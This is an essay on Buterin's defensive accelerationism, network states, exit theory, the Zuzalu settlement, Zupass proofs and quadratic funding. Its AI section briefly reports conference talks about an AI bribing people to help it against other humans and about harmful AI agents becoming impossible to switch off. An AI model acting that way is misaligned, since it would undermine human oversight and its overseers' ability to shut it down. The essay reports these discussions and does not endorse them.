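# Network States, Pop-up Cities and Exit Politics around Defensive Accelerationism

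## Defensive accelerationism, network states and the idea of exit

Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) is a programme for steering technology that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed in November 2023. Its supporters want to speed up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, without concentrating power in a few governments or companies. Many are also interested in founding new communities. Some have rented a resort for two months, some have opened permanent campuses, and others hope to live under laws they make themselves. These ventures reflect an older political idea that economists and political scientists call exit, in which people let down by an institution leave it or build a rival instead of staying to change it.

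The technology programme and the settlements have different origins, and the ties between them are looser than the shared guest lists suggest.

### Technology that favours defence

Buterin set out d/acc in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a blog essay dated 27 November. He was responding to the "techno-optimist manifesto" that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published a month earlier. Andreessen wanted more technology and trusted markets to supply it. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement with a similar outlook, was gaining followers at the same time.

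Buterin agreed with much of this. He pointed out that on a chart of life expectancy over the past century, even the two world wars are dips in a steep climb, and he thought that even a decade of delay would do great harm. He disagreed about direction, because he did not believe that the pursuit of profit alone would lead to the right technologies. For example, he credited the ozone layer's recovery to governments agreeing to the Montreal Protocol and keeping to it. AI worried him most, because it might cause human extinction or let a handful of people rule everyone else. He also disliked many of the remedies, because they gave a small group "extreme and opaque power" and relied on its wisdom.

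The "d" stands for several words, and Buterin names four. Defence means favouring technology that protects people over technology that helps someone attack them. Decentralisation means that this protection should not depend on one authority that could later misuse it. Democracy covers tools that help a group discover what it agrees on, such as pol.is, a website whose software looks for statements that opposing camps both accept. Buterin admits that calling these tools defensive is somewhat forced, since nobody is attacking anybody. Differential refers to the relative speed at which technologies are developed. It comes from "differential technology development", an idea in the literature of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. University of Oxford researchers explained the idea in 2022 as speeding up technologies that reduce risk and holding back those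 that raise it.

Buterin's argument depends on the balance between attack and defence. He uses "attack" broadly, for any act against other people's interests that they feel they must respond to. Some inventions make such acts easier to commit, and others make them easier to withstand. Where people can withstand them easily, fewer die and less effort goes into conflict. He also claims that free and self-governing communities last longer where attack is hard, which matters more for the settlements. His main example is Switzerland, which leaves much of its power to the cantons, settles major questions by referendum, and has mountains around it. He also cites island states and the upland peoples of Zomia, whom the anthropologist James C. Scott described. The open Eurasian steppe is his example of the opposite. In *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, a 2024 interview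 for the podcast 80,000 Hours, he said the aim was to make the world "look more like mountains and rivers".

On this view, defensive technology can protect people as mountains do, because it removes occasions for coercion. If scientists can make a vaccine quickly, officials have less reason to police the people who spread a disease. If software is hard to break into, the police have less reason to read everyone's messages in search of hackers. Buterin sorts these technologies into four groups. Large-scale physical defence includes missile shields, though he thinks people underrate resilience, such as power and food supplies that keep going when trade breaks down. Small-scale physical defence means protection from disease. Cyber defence deals with attacks where any reasonable person can identify the attacker, such as theft from a digital wallet. Information defence deals with less clear-cut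 cases, such as rumours whose truth people dispute.

Buterin's argument has obvious gaps. His historical evidence is a handful of cases he picked himself, and mountains have protected warlords as well as direct democracies. He concedes that many technologies resist classification. He also told 80,000 Hours that strong defence in one domain can make up for weak defence in another, but a reader commenting on the interview replied that good cyber defence does not seem to offset a weakness against biological weapons. This objection is serious because it casts doubt on whether there is a single balance between offence and defence to shift. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, by the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), admires the essay but points out that Buterin wants more investment in protective technology than profit alone would bring, and never specifies what changes to the market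 would produce it.

### The network state

Sixteen months before the d/acc essay, on 4 July 2022, the technology investor Balaji Srinivasan had released the first version of a book, *The Network State*. Buterin reviewed it nine days later in *What do I think about network states?* (2022), and quoted its shortest definition. On that definition, a network state starts out as a "highly aligned online community" whose members can act together. It raises money from them to acquire land around the world, and in the end wins diplomatic recognition from existing states. Srinivasan's own summary in *The Network State* gives seven steps:

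1. Found a "startup society", an online community with larger ambitions. Its founder has as much legitimacy as people confer by joining.
2. Organise the members into a "network union" that acts together for their common benefit.
3. Hold meetings in person, of growing size and length, and meanwhile build an internal economy that runs on cryptocurrency.
4. Crowdfund apartments, houses and eventually whole towns where members can live together.
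5. Link these scattered properties over the internet into a "network archipelago", which members enter with a digital passport.
6. Conduct a census on a blockchain, a shared ledger that outsiders can audit, to prove the society's population, income and holdings of land.
7. Negotiate recognition from at least one existing government, and from there gradually gain sovereignty.

People trying to found a country have usually started with land and a flag. Srinivasan proposes gathering the people first and acquiring land only once they trust one another. He compares recognition as a state to a stock-exchange listing, since companies start out private and can go public as they grow. He envisions millions of citizens and billions in income.

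*On Network States*, a chapter of The Network State, goes through a longer definition part by part and adds several more demanding requirements. Members must share a "moral innovation", a principle that they accept and the rest of the world rejects, which can be as modest as the belief that sugar is bad. They must recognise a founder as their leader. On entry they sign a "social smart contract", a digital agreement that gives the administrators limited powers over them, such as freezing a deposit or locking someone out of the buildings. The surrounding country's police handle physical crime until a government recognises the network state, so for most of its development it is a private club that owns property under other countries' laws.

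Srinivasan wants founders to keep concentrated authority because he thinks difficult decisions require it. A member's main protection against a bad founder is the freedom to leave at any time and start another society. In *The Network State*, an essay on the same idea published by 1729, he includes "a polity that prizes exit above voice" among the definitions of a network state. Programmers call this kind of exit forking, in which developers who disagree copy a project and take it in two directions.

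He defends founder rule by analogy with companies. He argues that Ford's internal arrangements are ethical, whatever form they take, so long as the staff agreed to them and can quit. He grants that the argument is harder to make for a company like Google, which most people outside China cannot fully avoid, and that those people might want some say in how it runs. The same must hold for governments, because staying counts as consent only where leaving is practical, and for most people leaving a country is much less practical than quitting a job.

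### Hirschman on leaving and complaining

The vocabulary of exit and voice comes from the economist Albert O. Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. As Hirschman (1978) restates the distinction in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, people who are unhappy with an organisation can exit, by taking their business elsewhere, or use voice, by staying and complaining in the hope of improving matters. He thought economists had neglected voice because they admired competition, and political scientists had neglected exit because they studied participation and protest.

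Hirschman got the idea from a puzzle about the Nigerian railways, which performed badly even though trucks were competing with them for freight. In his explanation, summarised in the Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman*, the shippers who minded bad service most, and who would have complained most loudly, were the quickest to switch to trucks. The government owned and subsidised the railways, so the lost revenue hardly affected the managers, who now faced fewer complaints. Labaree (2021), in *The Problem of Public Schools in a Liberal Democracy*, describes the departures as a safety valve when they should have been a wake-up call. Hirschman saw the same danger in American public schools. When the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, the public school loses its best critics, which may harm it more than the lost enrolment pushes it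 to improve.

Loyalty, the book's remaining term, is an attachment that makes people slower to leave. *The Efficacy of Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a reader's review of the book, states that loyalty "holds exit at bay and activates voice". A loyal customer still sees the faults but stays longer to argue about them, even when leaving would be more convenient.

Exit is not bad in itself. Its effects depend largely on whether the institution suffers when people leave, and on who leaves. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a fiftieth-anniversary reassessment of the book, predicts that leaders will respond to discontent when members can leave easily and also when they cannot leave at all. It predicts less response in between, presumably because some people can leave and the rest cannot, so a leader can let the first group go and ignore the second. Most countries are in this middle range.

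Hirschman's 1978 article extended the argument to states, and it now reads like a commentary on Srinivasan. He collected anthropologists' accounts of peoples who lived without a central government and settled quarrels by moving away. Among the Nambikuara of Brazil, Claude Lévi-Strauss reported, families who found a chief too exacting joined another band. The arrangement was stable and kept conflict low. It also kept the bands small, and once moving away became the normal answer to a dispute, people had little use for political argument. Hirschman noted that such societies were no match for larger ones that were centrally organised and hard to leave. He also noted that in modern countries the power to "vote with one's feet" depends on income and wealth. In the United States, racial discrimination made that power even more unequal, and he blamed this inequality for the partial ruin of the big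 cities.

### Tiebout's market in towns

One of the two works Hirschman cited for the opposing, more hopeful view was the economist Charles Tiebout's short article *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). Tiebout was responding to Paul Samuelson and Richard Musgrave, who had shown that no ordinary market can settle how much a government should spend on public goods, meaning goods that everyone enjoys in common. A sensible voter will understate how much he wants them, hoping that others will pay. Tiebout argued that this holds for national defence but need not hold for schools, parks and police, because towns supply those and people choose their town. Someone who moves to a town with good schools and high taxes, or stays in one, cannot avoid revealing what he wants, much as a buyer does in a market.

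To make the argument exact he built an extreme model with seven assumptions:

1. Residents are fully mobile, and move to the town that best satisfies their fixed preferences.
2. They know about all the differences between towns in taxes and services, and react to them.
3. They have a large number of towns to choose from.
4. Jobs tie nobody to a place. Tiebout suggests imagining that everyone lives on dividends.
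5. No town's services bring benefits or harms to another town.
6. For each pattern of services there is a best town size, the one at which the average cost is lowest, because some resource is in fixed supply. A town whose residents need 500 yards of beach for 13,000 people cannot double in size if it has only 600.
7. Towns below their best size try to attract residents, towns above it try to shed them, and towns at it try to keep their numbers constant.

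Under these conditions people sort themselves, and public spending comes close to what they would have asked for if they had stated their preferences honestly. *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States* (2024), a later textbook account, brings the model closer to the network state. In this account, residents drive out wasteful local governments much as customers drive out wasteful firms, and a new town may form to attract a group that no existing town suits. Founders of new communities are in effect offering to add more towns.

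Tiebout knew that his assumptions were unrealistic, and in the same article he drops the assumption that one town's services do not affect other towns. A community benefits if its neighbour sprays its elms against disease, and suffers if its neighbour enforces the law badly. Where such effects are large enough, he writes, "some form of integration may be indicated", and he points to the state police and the FBI. The founding paper of the competitive view therefore contains the main exception to it. Competition between jurisdictions works for parks and schools, whose effects stay local, but gives no assurance about activities that harm other jurisdictions.

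Mobility is the other doubtful assumption, and Buterin has supplied evidence against his own side. In *Why I Built Zuzalu*, Buterin (2023) observed that fewer than one in a hundred Russians had left the country even after it invaded Ukraine, and concluded that mass emigration is far from a solution to large political problems. The person in Tiebout's model, who knows every option and lives on dividends, fairly describes a remote worker with savings in cryptocurrency but few other people.

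### Zones, charter cities and Buterin's three types

In Srinivasan's plan, a society gets its own laws only at the end. A quicker way is to ask an existing state for an exception. A zone is a territory inside a country that the state exempts from some of its laws. The familiar kind is the special economic zone, where a government cuts tariffs, taxes or paperwork to attract investors. China opened its most famous one, in Shenzhen, in 1980. In 2009 the economist Paul Romer, who later won a Nobel prize, proposed something more ambitious, the charter city. A government would set aside empty land, write a charter with the rules for a new city, and let anyone who liked the rules move in. Settlers and investors might doubt that a poor country would keep its word, so Romer suggested that a richer foreign state guarantee the charter. The foreign guarantor is one reason charter cities have faced charges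 of neo-colonialism ever since.

Buterin's *Let a thousand societies bloom* (17 December 2025) divides the field into tribes, hubs and zones. A tribe is a community with a common culture whose members may live anywhere. He thinks modern societies have too little between individuals and the states and giant companies above them. Churches and clubs used to fill the gap, but they are local, and the communities people now care about often span continents.

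A hub is a lasting physical place where a tribe lives out its culture. If the members care about health, the hub should have a restaurant that serves healthy food; if they care about secure computing, it should run on hardware that anyone can inspect. A hub in a city can be as small as its members like because the city supplies everything else, but a hub outside a city has to supply everything itself. Buterin's model for a workable size for such a hub is Longyearbyen, an Arctic town of 2,600 people with a hospital, a school and about ten restaurants, and he doubts that 100 people are enough.

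In his scheme, zones are for trying out new rules, while tribes and hubs are for trying out new habits. He uses "zone" broadly, with examples that include Próspera in Honduras; Gelephu Mindfulness City, which Bhutan's government is building near the Indian border; California Forever, a planned American city that needs little more than municipal powers; and Liberland, a micronation on land that no country claims. Only Próspera and Gelephu are clearly zones in the ordinary sense of areas that a state exempts from its own laws.

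He finds three kinds of people behind zones. Libertarians want a place where they can do as they please, and accept that it will be small and remote. Developmentalists want growth by methods that have already worked, and often cite Shenzhen. Social technologists treat government as a technology and want to invent better versions of it. These motives mix, so one way to judge a particular zone is to ask which motive its backers would keep if they had to choose.

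Buterin has moved some way from Srinivasan's position here. He expects most legal experiments to happen in zones and few in new countries, because governments almost never give up sovereignty, but a zone lets them share in what its residents build. He also expects tribes and zones to stay mostly separate, because gathering an interesting crowd and drafting a legal code take different skills. He predicts that communities will rent space from zones, much as temporary settlements already borrow space from permanent hubs.

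### What ties the settlements to d/acc

Zuzalu, the gathering that set off most of the later ones, came before the term d/acc. Buterin and a small team brought about 200 people to a resort in Montenegro on 25 March 2023, and the gathering ended on 25 May, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Vitalik Buterin Exclusive Interview*. Buterin's d/acc essay followed six months later. In his October 2023 account of how Zuzalu began, he mentions Srinivasan's book, his own writing on crypto cities and his sense that the discussion had stayed theoretical for too long, but not defensive technology. So d/acc cannot have been the reason for Zuzalu. In the November essay, however, Buterin praises Zupass, an identity tool from the settlement that lets people prove they are residents without revealing which ones, as an illustration of d/acc principles.

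Buterin draws an explicit analogy between culture and technology in *Let a thousand societies bloom*. He argues that culture goes wrong when leaders impose it from above, when people merely preserve it, and when they leave it entirely to individual choice. He then remarks that these errors correspond to the three corners of the "d/acc triangle", which stand for approaches to technology that he also finds insufficient. This similarity does not make a campus in Thailand a defensive technology.

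The 2023 essay offers a better link, though Buterin does not pursue it. If small self-governing communities survive best where attack is hard, then anyone who wants many such communities has a reason to want d/acc. But the technologies on his list guard against disease, theft and fraud, and none protects a settlement from its host government, which can withdraw its permission. Buterin partly concedes this when he says that a real country needs either its neighbours' approval or an army.

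The overlap of people and money is much clearer. Buterin founded d/acc, conceived Zuzalu and paid for a substantial part of it. In The Network State Podcast's *Vitalik on Starting New Countries, Upgrading Ethereum, and Improving Yourself*, Srinivasan introduced him as "my friend" and first guest. Mark Lutter, a leading advocate of charter cities, interviewed Buterin at Zuzalu for a series carried on the Charter Cities Institute's podcast. Buterin thanked both Srinivasan and Lutter for comments on the December 2025 essay.

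The d/acc movement also holds its own meetings within Ethereum's conferences. Devcon, Ethereum's main conference, hosted a one-day d/acc summit on 14 November 2024, and *d/acc Discovery Day* (Devcon, 2024) lists Buterin among the organisers. The themes were cryptographic security, public debate, pandemic prevention, brain technology and longevity, physical resilience and decentralised AI. d/acc Day (2025) took place on 19 November 2025 at a sister event in Buenos Aires, with talks on secure chips, encrypted computing, clean air and long Covid. It had no session on pop-up cities or network states; a talk about Bhutan's innovation programme came closest. The same people attend d/acc meetings and pop-up cities, but d/acc's organisers build their own programmes around laboratory research and software.

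Próspera has the weakest connection to d/acc of all. Honduras passed the law behind it in 2013, ten years before either Zuzalu or d/acc, and its founders drew on charter cities and libertarian thought. Vitalia, a Zuzalu offshoot for people interested in longevity, later held its gathering there, and Buterin has visited. He found it attractive, with about 100 residents, a good deal of local involvement and one restaurant within walking distance. He was most interested in its plan to replace much of regulation with compulsory liability insurance, an idea he traces to economists such as Robin Hanson.

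## Zuzalu, the two-month settlement in Montenegro

Buterin started Zuzalu because he was tired of theorising about new societies and wanted to put people in one place and see what happened. In *Vitalik Buterin Discusses The 2-Month Zuzalu Experiment* (2023), an interview the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless recorded on the settlement's last day, he described the debate up to then as "blabbers counter-blabbing each other".

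Buterin chose the size by looking at existing gatherings. Crypto conferences attract thousands of people but last a week at most. Hacker houses, where programmers live and work together, can last for years but rarely hold more than twenty. Zuzalu would fall between them, with 200 people for two months. Buterin thought this was enough people for smaller groups to form, yet few enough that everyone would recognise most faces. He also expected people to behave differently than they do at a conference, because two months is long enough to become normal life. The name deliberately means nothing in any language.

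### An off-season resort and a chain of invitations

Four people began work on Zuzalu in January 2023, and by February there were eight. They chose Luštica Bay, a new resort on the Adriatic coast. Its apartments are normally expensive, but the team paid far less by renting a hundred at once for months when the resort is usually empty.

Buterin also had political reasons for choosing Montenegro. When he first visited in 2022, officials talked to him about a possible crypto law, and the government gave him citizenship. According to Fortune (2023), Milojko Spajić, then finance minister, took credit for a photograph of Buterin with his new passport. Spajić hoped that visits by crypto experts would bring investment and jobs. The article was about Do Kwon, a fugitive crypto entrepreneur who had also chosen Montenegro, as a hideout. Buterin told the Charter Cities Institute podcast that he also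 knew people there who could handle the logistics.

To fill the apartments, the team invited about a dozen people and asked them to invite others. It also sent an application form to Ethereum developers, the longevity and biotech industry, and European rationalists, members of a movement devoted to clear reasoning who often worry about AI. Buterin had met some of the rationalists at a meetup in Vienna three months earlier. Who came depended heavily on whom he knew. He admitted that the longevity side was weaker than the crypto side because he had funded longevity research for years without becoming a full member of that community. He advised founders of cities to build around their own passion or to add someone to the core team who has the passion they lack.

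Subsidies kept the price down for residents, who got free breakfast on a budget of $15 a person a day. Buterin wrote that the subsidies let in many people who were not rich, though most were "still quite elite" in their social connections. His essay gives neither the total cost nor the rent, so readers cannot estimate from it what such a settlement would cost without a wealthy patron.

Besides its 200 residents, Zuzalu had visitors who typically came for a week or two. David Hoffman, the Bankless host, who lived there throughout, estimated that there were about 600 visitors. Most weeks had a theme, such as synthetic biology, public goods, cryptography, new cities and network states, AI, or longevity, so that specialists with little time could come for the relevant week. Buterin came to regard the theme weeks as one of the event's main mistakes. Universities run courses side by side over months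 because people remember what they encounter repeatedly, whereas Zuzalu's residents heard about nothing but cryptography for a week and then hardly heard about it again. He said that if he did it again, he would have fewer theme weeks and more classes at a fixed time every week.

### What the organisers planned and what residents started

The organisers planned a few things in detail. They took over a local restaurant for part of each day to serve a breakfast buffet loosely based on the diet of Bryan Johnson, a millionaire who devotes his life to slowing his own ageing. They equipped a meeting room and set up a web page where any resident could book it without asking permission. The research group 0xPARC built Zupass, an identity system.

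Residents did much of the rest. Hoffman led a group into the cold sea at eight every morning. Others cooked hot pot or Ukrainian food together, organised hikes, and after about a month started karaoke sessions. An AI group formed spontaneously, and synthetic biologists brought a brick they had made from carbon dioxide. It is not always clear who started what. Buterin's essay lists a gym on an apartment balcony among the organisers' projects, but in an interview with Lifespan.io, a longevity news site, he agreed with the interviewer that residents had set it up for themselves.

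Buterin noticed that an activity usually succeeded if one person was willing to champion it and otherwise faded, however many people liked the idea. For example, the cold plunges had a champion, but food beyond breakfast mostly did not.

Digital money mattered less than Buterin had hoped. Many residents used a local business that started delivering to the resort and accepted stablecoins, which are crypto tokens whose value follows the dollar. But residents mostly did things for one another for free, because they knew each other. Buterin concluded that 200 people are enough for a community but too few for an economy.

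### Who decided what

Buterin and the small team chose the place, the dates, the budget and the first guests before anyone arrived. During the event they avoided looking like a government. Buterin told the Charter Cities Institute podcast that they tried to play down the idea of a core team and even "deny its existence to some extent", though he conceded that this could become dishonest. He thought the informality gave protection, because if nobody has an official position, nobody can claim a right to keep one, and members can more easily replace people who govern badly. He limited this argument to young, experimental projects. A common objection to groups without formal structure is that an informal clique ends up running them, with no rules to restrain it. Buterin's argument also assumes that members can replace the people in charge, which is difficult when one of those people is paying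 for much of the event.

Hoffman wrote in *Zuzalu and Ethereum's Infinite Frontier* that rough consensus determined who belonged to the core team, and that people who wanted to influence the settlement had to carry out their ideas themselves. This gave energetic residents the freedom to shape events and customs, but it gave nobody a vote on the budget or the guest list.

According to Buterin, no one even considered a DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, whose members make decisions by voting on a blockchain, where software can carry out the result. He thought 200 people were too few, two months was too short, or both. This is surprising from a co-founder of Ethereum but sensible, since the largest decisions had already been made and anyone who disliked the arrangements could wait until 25 May. He also refused to issue a coin when one or two people asked for one. One resident wanted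 a token for exchanging favours, which Buterin thought would be fun to try, but his interviewer, Mark Lutter, expected people to speculate on it.

Residents held polls, which Buterin valued, along with pol.is and a shared online whiteboard, as ways to express preferences without going through gatekeepers. But 0xPARC's *What’s Possible With the Zuzalu Passport?* (2023), a design note from the first week, describes polls in which administrators write the questions and residents have 48 hours to answer. Under that design, the organisers would control the agenda even if residents voted freely.

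### How Zupass proves membership without a name

Zupass uses an open-source protocol called Semaphore to let residents prove that they are on the guest list without giving their names. A settlement of ten people, in which Ana is the seventh to join, can illustrate the method.

1. Ana enters the email address she registered with, then the code she receives. Her phone creates two long random numbers, *a* and *b*, which she keeps secret.
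2. The phone calculates Hash(*a*, *b*). A hash function scrambles its input into a short string. The same input always gives the same string, but nobody can work back from the string to the input.
3. The organisers add this string to a public list, where it is entry 7 of 10. They may know that entry 7 is Ana's, but she will never mention it again.
4. Software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single string remains, called the root. Ten entries do not pair off evenly, so in this example blanks bring the list up to sixteen, and four rounds are enough. Programmers call this structure a Merkle tree.
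5. Ana could now prove that she is on the list by showing entry 7 with four other strings: entry 8, the hash covering entries 5 and 6, the one covering 1 to 4, and the one covering 9 to 16. Anyone could combine these in order and arrive at the root. But they would then know which entry was hers.
6. Her phone therefore keeps all of this to itself and produces a zero-knowledge proof. This is a piece of data that convinces a checker that she knows two secret numbers and a set of strings leading to the root, without revealing any of them. The other nine members could each produce an equally good proof, so the checker learns only that one of the ten is at the door.

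The tree keeps the work small. Each doubling of the membership adds one round of hashing, so 200 residents would need eight rounds.

Anonymity makes it harder to stop people from voting twice. Semaphore prevents double voting with a number called a nullifier, for which course notes from the University of Belgrade (2026) give a formula. If Ana votes in poll 12, her phone calculates Hash(*a*, 12) and sends it with her vote. The proof also shows that this number was calculated from the same *a* used to create an entry on the list, so she cannot make one up. The polling site, Zupoll, records the nullifier and rejects any second vote she sends in poll 12, because her phone can only produce the same number again. In poll 13 she gets a different number that looks unrelated, so nobody can connect her two votes.

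The method hides Ana only among the other members, so if all ten vote yes, everyone knows how she voted. Whoever keeps the list can add a fake member and cast an extra vote. Ana can also sell her vote, because showing a buyer the number *a* is enough to identify her nullifier. According to the Belgrade notes, Semaphore does not guarantee an honest count either. 0xPARC knew of a system that makes buying votes harder but suggested leaving it until later, which was reasonable for low-stakes polls among neighbours.

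Residents used Zupass to enter venues, vote, and post under a number on Zucast, a message board like Twitter. They could also collect digital stamps, such as the one Hoffman received for cooking a community dinner. 0xPARC had more ambitious ideas, including votes weighted by a "Zuzalu Citizen Score" and rewards for voting for outcomes that turned out to be "correct", but the Zupoll that Hoffman describes gave each resident one vote.

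Buterin was pleased with the software, which began as clunky hackathon code and improved quickly because users complained about it. He also made the main criticism, that formal systems do not yet add much in a group of 150 or 200 people who mostly know one another by sight.

### What people said about AI

AI was not one of the subjects Buterin had planned Zuzalu around, but it drew some of the largest crowds. He recalled more than 100 people at discussions of AI, compared with about 30 at cryptography lectures. Lutter said that one week everybody was thinking about their "P(doom)", the probability they put on AI causing a catastrophe. Some people seriously said there was no point in extending human life because AI would soon end it.

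The best record of a single day is *From Asimov’s Laws to Ethereum’s Protocol* (2023), the programme for 7 May from Flashbots, a group that studies profits from reordering blockchain transactions. Jessica Taylor surveyed research since 2008 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed why common training methods might fail to achieve it. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, argued for what he called reform alignment. Saffron Huang presented five studies with 2,508 participants, in which people who did not know their own position in a group tended to choose the rule that an AI assistant should help the worst-off first.

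Other speakers discussed uses of cryptography. Barry Whitehat considered an AI that bribes people to help it against other humans. He reasoned that if people cannot prove they did what the AI asked, it cannot verify that the bribe worked and has little reason to pay. Daniel Kang proposed using zero-knowledge proofs to audit machine-learning systems that companies keep secret.

Buterin's talk, "AI Dystopias vs. AI Utopias", listed sudden extinction alongside permanent totalitarian rule. He paired these fears again in the d/acc essay that November, which is some evidence that he was working out that position at Zuzalu.

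Government control received less attention. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Flashbots listed "6 Months Moratorium: Game Theory and Decision Theory" under the afternoon tea break. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, spoke at a larger AI summit at Zuzalu that month. Buterin was doubtful about a pause, telling Lifespan.io that he did not see how anyone could enforce one, that imposing one on other countries might cause serious conflict, and that it would delay longevity research. He was open to more care and to slowing some specific things.

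Seed Club Ventures, an investment fund, hosted the summit, which grew from one planned day to four. Its summary, *AI x Crypto Summit at Zuzalu* (2023), reports positions ranging from Soares's certainty of doom to one speaker's view that AI will never be conscious and is therefore no worry. Elad Verbin, an investor in computing start-ups, warned the crypto developers present that decentralised computing could make harmful AI agents impossible to switch off. Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, closed with a case for open-source AI, asking whether people were comfortable with a closed laboratory leading the field. The fund was enthusiastic about open models, but it had a financial interest in them as an investor in Mostaque's company. Its summary makes Buterin sound nearly as pessimistic as Soares, but in his own interview he put the chance that the pessimists were right at "far from 100%"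 and found it hard to accept that it was above half.

Buterin thought the discussion useful but "kind of chaotic", because many listeners had never heard these arguments and a three-day conference could not settle the differences. The summit's organisers recorded most of the talks, leaving out some at the speakers' request. They mentioned no joint statement or plan of action, and summarised the common ground as the idea that aligning AI is largely a matter of aligning people. Deger Turan told Hoffman something similar in Bankless' *Revolutionizing AI* (2023), a podcast recorded with Soares at Zuzalu.

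### Buterin's verdict and other people's

Just over four months after the event, Buterin judged that the format worked. People came and, by his account, almost all enjoyed it. No country supplied more than a third of the residents, and the largest groups came from the United States and China. Buterin wanted this mix so that one country's internal quarrels would not dominate. The residents were otherwise much alike. Crypto people outnumbered everyone else, many residents were young, and about a third were already digital nomads. Few families with children came, and those who did stayed only a few days.

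He was less sure of Zuzalu's purpose. Many movements, he said, grow quickly and then stop once they have recruited everyone already inclined to join, and he wondered whether Zuzalu might do better to accept that limit. His models were universities and monasteries, which influence the world without overturning it. He told Bankless that synthetic biologists and Ethereum developers liked each other, but that nothing substantive had yet come of the planned mixing. Longevity enthusiasts and people from Próspera did begin working together more closely. In *Let a thousand societies bloom*, in December 2025, he still thought 200 people an excellent size, though he admitted that the socialising had sometimes been too much for him.

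The evidence that residents were satisfied comes mainly from Buterin and other participants. In a poll about ten days in, nobody said they would stay away from another Zuzalu, and about 15 people raised their hands when Buterin asked who was thinking of organising their own. The respondents had cleared two months to attend and were living at a subsidised resort, so the unanimous result shows that the organisers had picked their guests well but is weak evidence of how much other people would have liked it.

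Tiffany (2024), in *Meet Me in the Eternal City* for *The Atlantic*, was much less enthusiastic. She visited during the talks on new cities and network states, and watched presenters in a geodesic dome pitch whole societies in an hour or less. Titus Gebel, a German entrepreneur, proposed cities where residents are customers and a company makes the important decisions. Dryden Brown, a founder of the planned city of Praxis, said more than once that he wanted to attract people with "that high IQ". Tiffany found many of these people charming, but heard in their pitches grandiosity, grievance, and a wish for a future "that belongs to them alone".

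Buterin's remarks to Bankless suggest that she saw the settlement at an unrepresentative moment. He said that visitors and residents cared about noticeably different things during the network-state events, and that "the tribes did not mesh". This is only a partial defence, because the organisers had chosen the theme and given the visitors a stage.

Visitors also changed the place in smaller ways. Early residents had learned the house rules, especially about privacy, but later arrivals had no orientation session, and strangers began asking Buterin for selfies again. Lutter worried that the status of well-known guests would spoil the equality of the early weeks. *Zuzalu and Pop-Up Cities* (2026), by the Ethereum funding platform Gitcoin, whose staff admire the event, made the more basic criticism that the method of invitation was opaque and made Zuzalu look exclusive.

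Montenegrins mostly had peripheral roles in Zuzalu, as officials, restaurant staff and the delivery business. Hoffman introduced some of them to crypto, which most said they had never learned about, and got three minutes to address the president and prime minister. Buterin was asked how a community like this should deal with its neighbours. He said that ideally it would find locals who already shared its interests, and that otherwise it needed some natural way to be useful to them, which he called "a challenge".

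## The pop-up cities and permanent hubs that followed Zuzalu

The first sequel, ZuConnect, opened in Istanbul five months after Zuzalu closed. It ran from 29 October to 11 November 2023, to coincide with Devconnect, an Ethereum conference. It was less than a quarter as long as Zuzalu but bigger, with about 300 full-time residents and more than 100 visitors by Gitcoin's count. Its organisers extended Zupass to event tickets, private Telegram groups and an anonymous chat bot.

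Buterin then recommended that the community decentralise Zuzalu so that anyone could start their own event. Around 20 groups did so within 18 months of the original. Some focused on one subject, such as Vitalia on longevity and Mu on programming. Others ended up in permanent buildings. Srinivasan's Network School in Malaysia came out of his own book rather than Zuzalu, but it drew many of the same people and hosted some of their events. It was the largest permanent hub until the local council closed it in July 2026.

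### The 2024 grants and quadratic funding

In 2024 the Zuzalu community awarded two rounds of grants to groups organising their own events and to software projects. *Town Hall + ETH 10yr anniversary* (2025), a set of slides from the community's meetings, lists the amounts. In the first quarter, 32 event projects shared 166.5 ether (Ethereum's currency) and 28 software projects shared 83.5. The pools were the same size in the second quarter, but only 14 events and 29 software projects received grants, so the average event grant rose from about 5 ether to about 12.

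The organisers divided the pools by quadratic funding, which Buterin had already tried at ZuConnect. He had proposed the method in 2018 with Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl, both economists. A sponsor puts up a pool, members of the public donate to the projects they like, and a formula uses the pattern of donations to divide the pool. If a project's donors give *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on up to *c*ₙ, the formula sets its total funding at

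*F* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

The donors have already paid part of this, and the sponsor adds the rest. Suppose three projects at a pop-up city each raise $100, and the sponsor has $5,400 to give away.

| Project | Donations | Total under the formula | Match due | Match paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared kitchen | 100 people give $1 | (100 × √1)² = $10,000 | $9,900 | $4,950 |
| Workshop | 10 people give $10 | (10 × √10)² = $1,000 | $900 | $450 |
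| Sculpture | 1 person gives $100 | (√100)² = $100 | $0 | $0 |

The matches due come to $10,800, twice what the sponsor has, so each project gets half of its match. The sculpture gets no match because only one person has shown they want it by donating.

The odd-looking formula answers the problem Samuelson posed about public goods, that people pay too little for them because each counts only her own benefit. It corrects for this exactly, in three steps:

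1. An extra dollar from a donor who has given *c* raises the project's funding by √*F* / √*c* dollars. For someone who has given $1 to the kitchen, that is $100.
2. She keeps giving until her last dollar buys her a dollar's worth of benefit. If one more dollar in the project is worth *v* to her, she stops when *v* × √*F* / √*c* = 1, which means √*c* = *v* × √*F*.
3. Add this up over all donors. The left side becomes √*F*, by the definition of *F*, and the right side becomes √*F* times the sum of everyone's *v*. So the *v*s add up to 1.

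The project therefore grows until the last dollar spent on it is worth a total of one dollar to its users, which is Samuelson's condition for the right amount of a public good.

The proof assumes that the sponsor can pay every match in full, which a fixed pool cannot guarantee. It also assumes that each donor is a different person who decides alone. If the sculpture's patron posed as 100 people giving $1 each, the match due would rise from zero to $9,900. An identity system like Zupass makes this harder, but it cannot stop friends from agreeing to fund one another's projects, which is a concern in a community where most people have lived together.

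### Edge City, Vitalia and Chiang Mai

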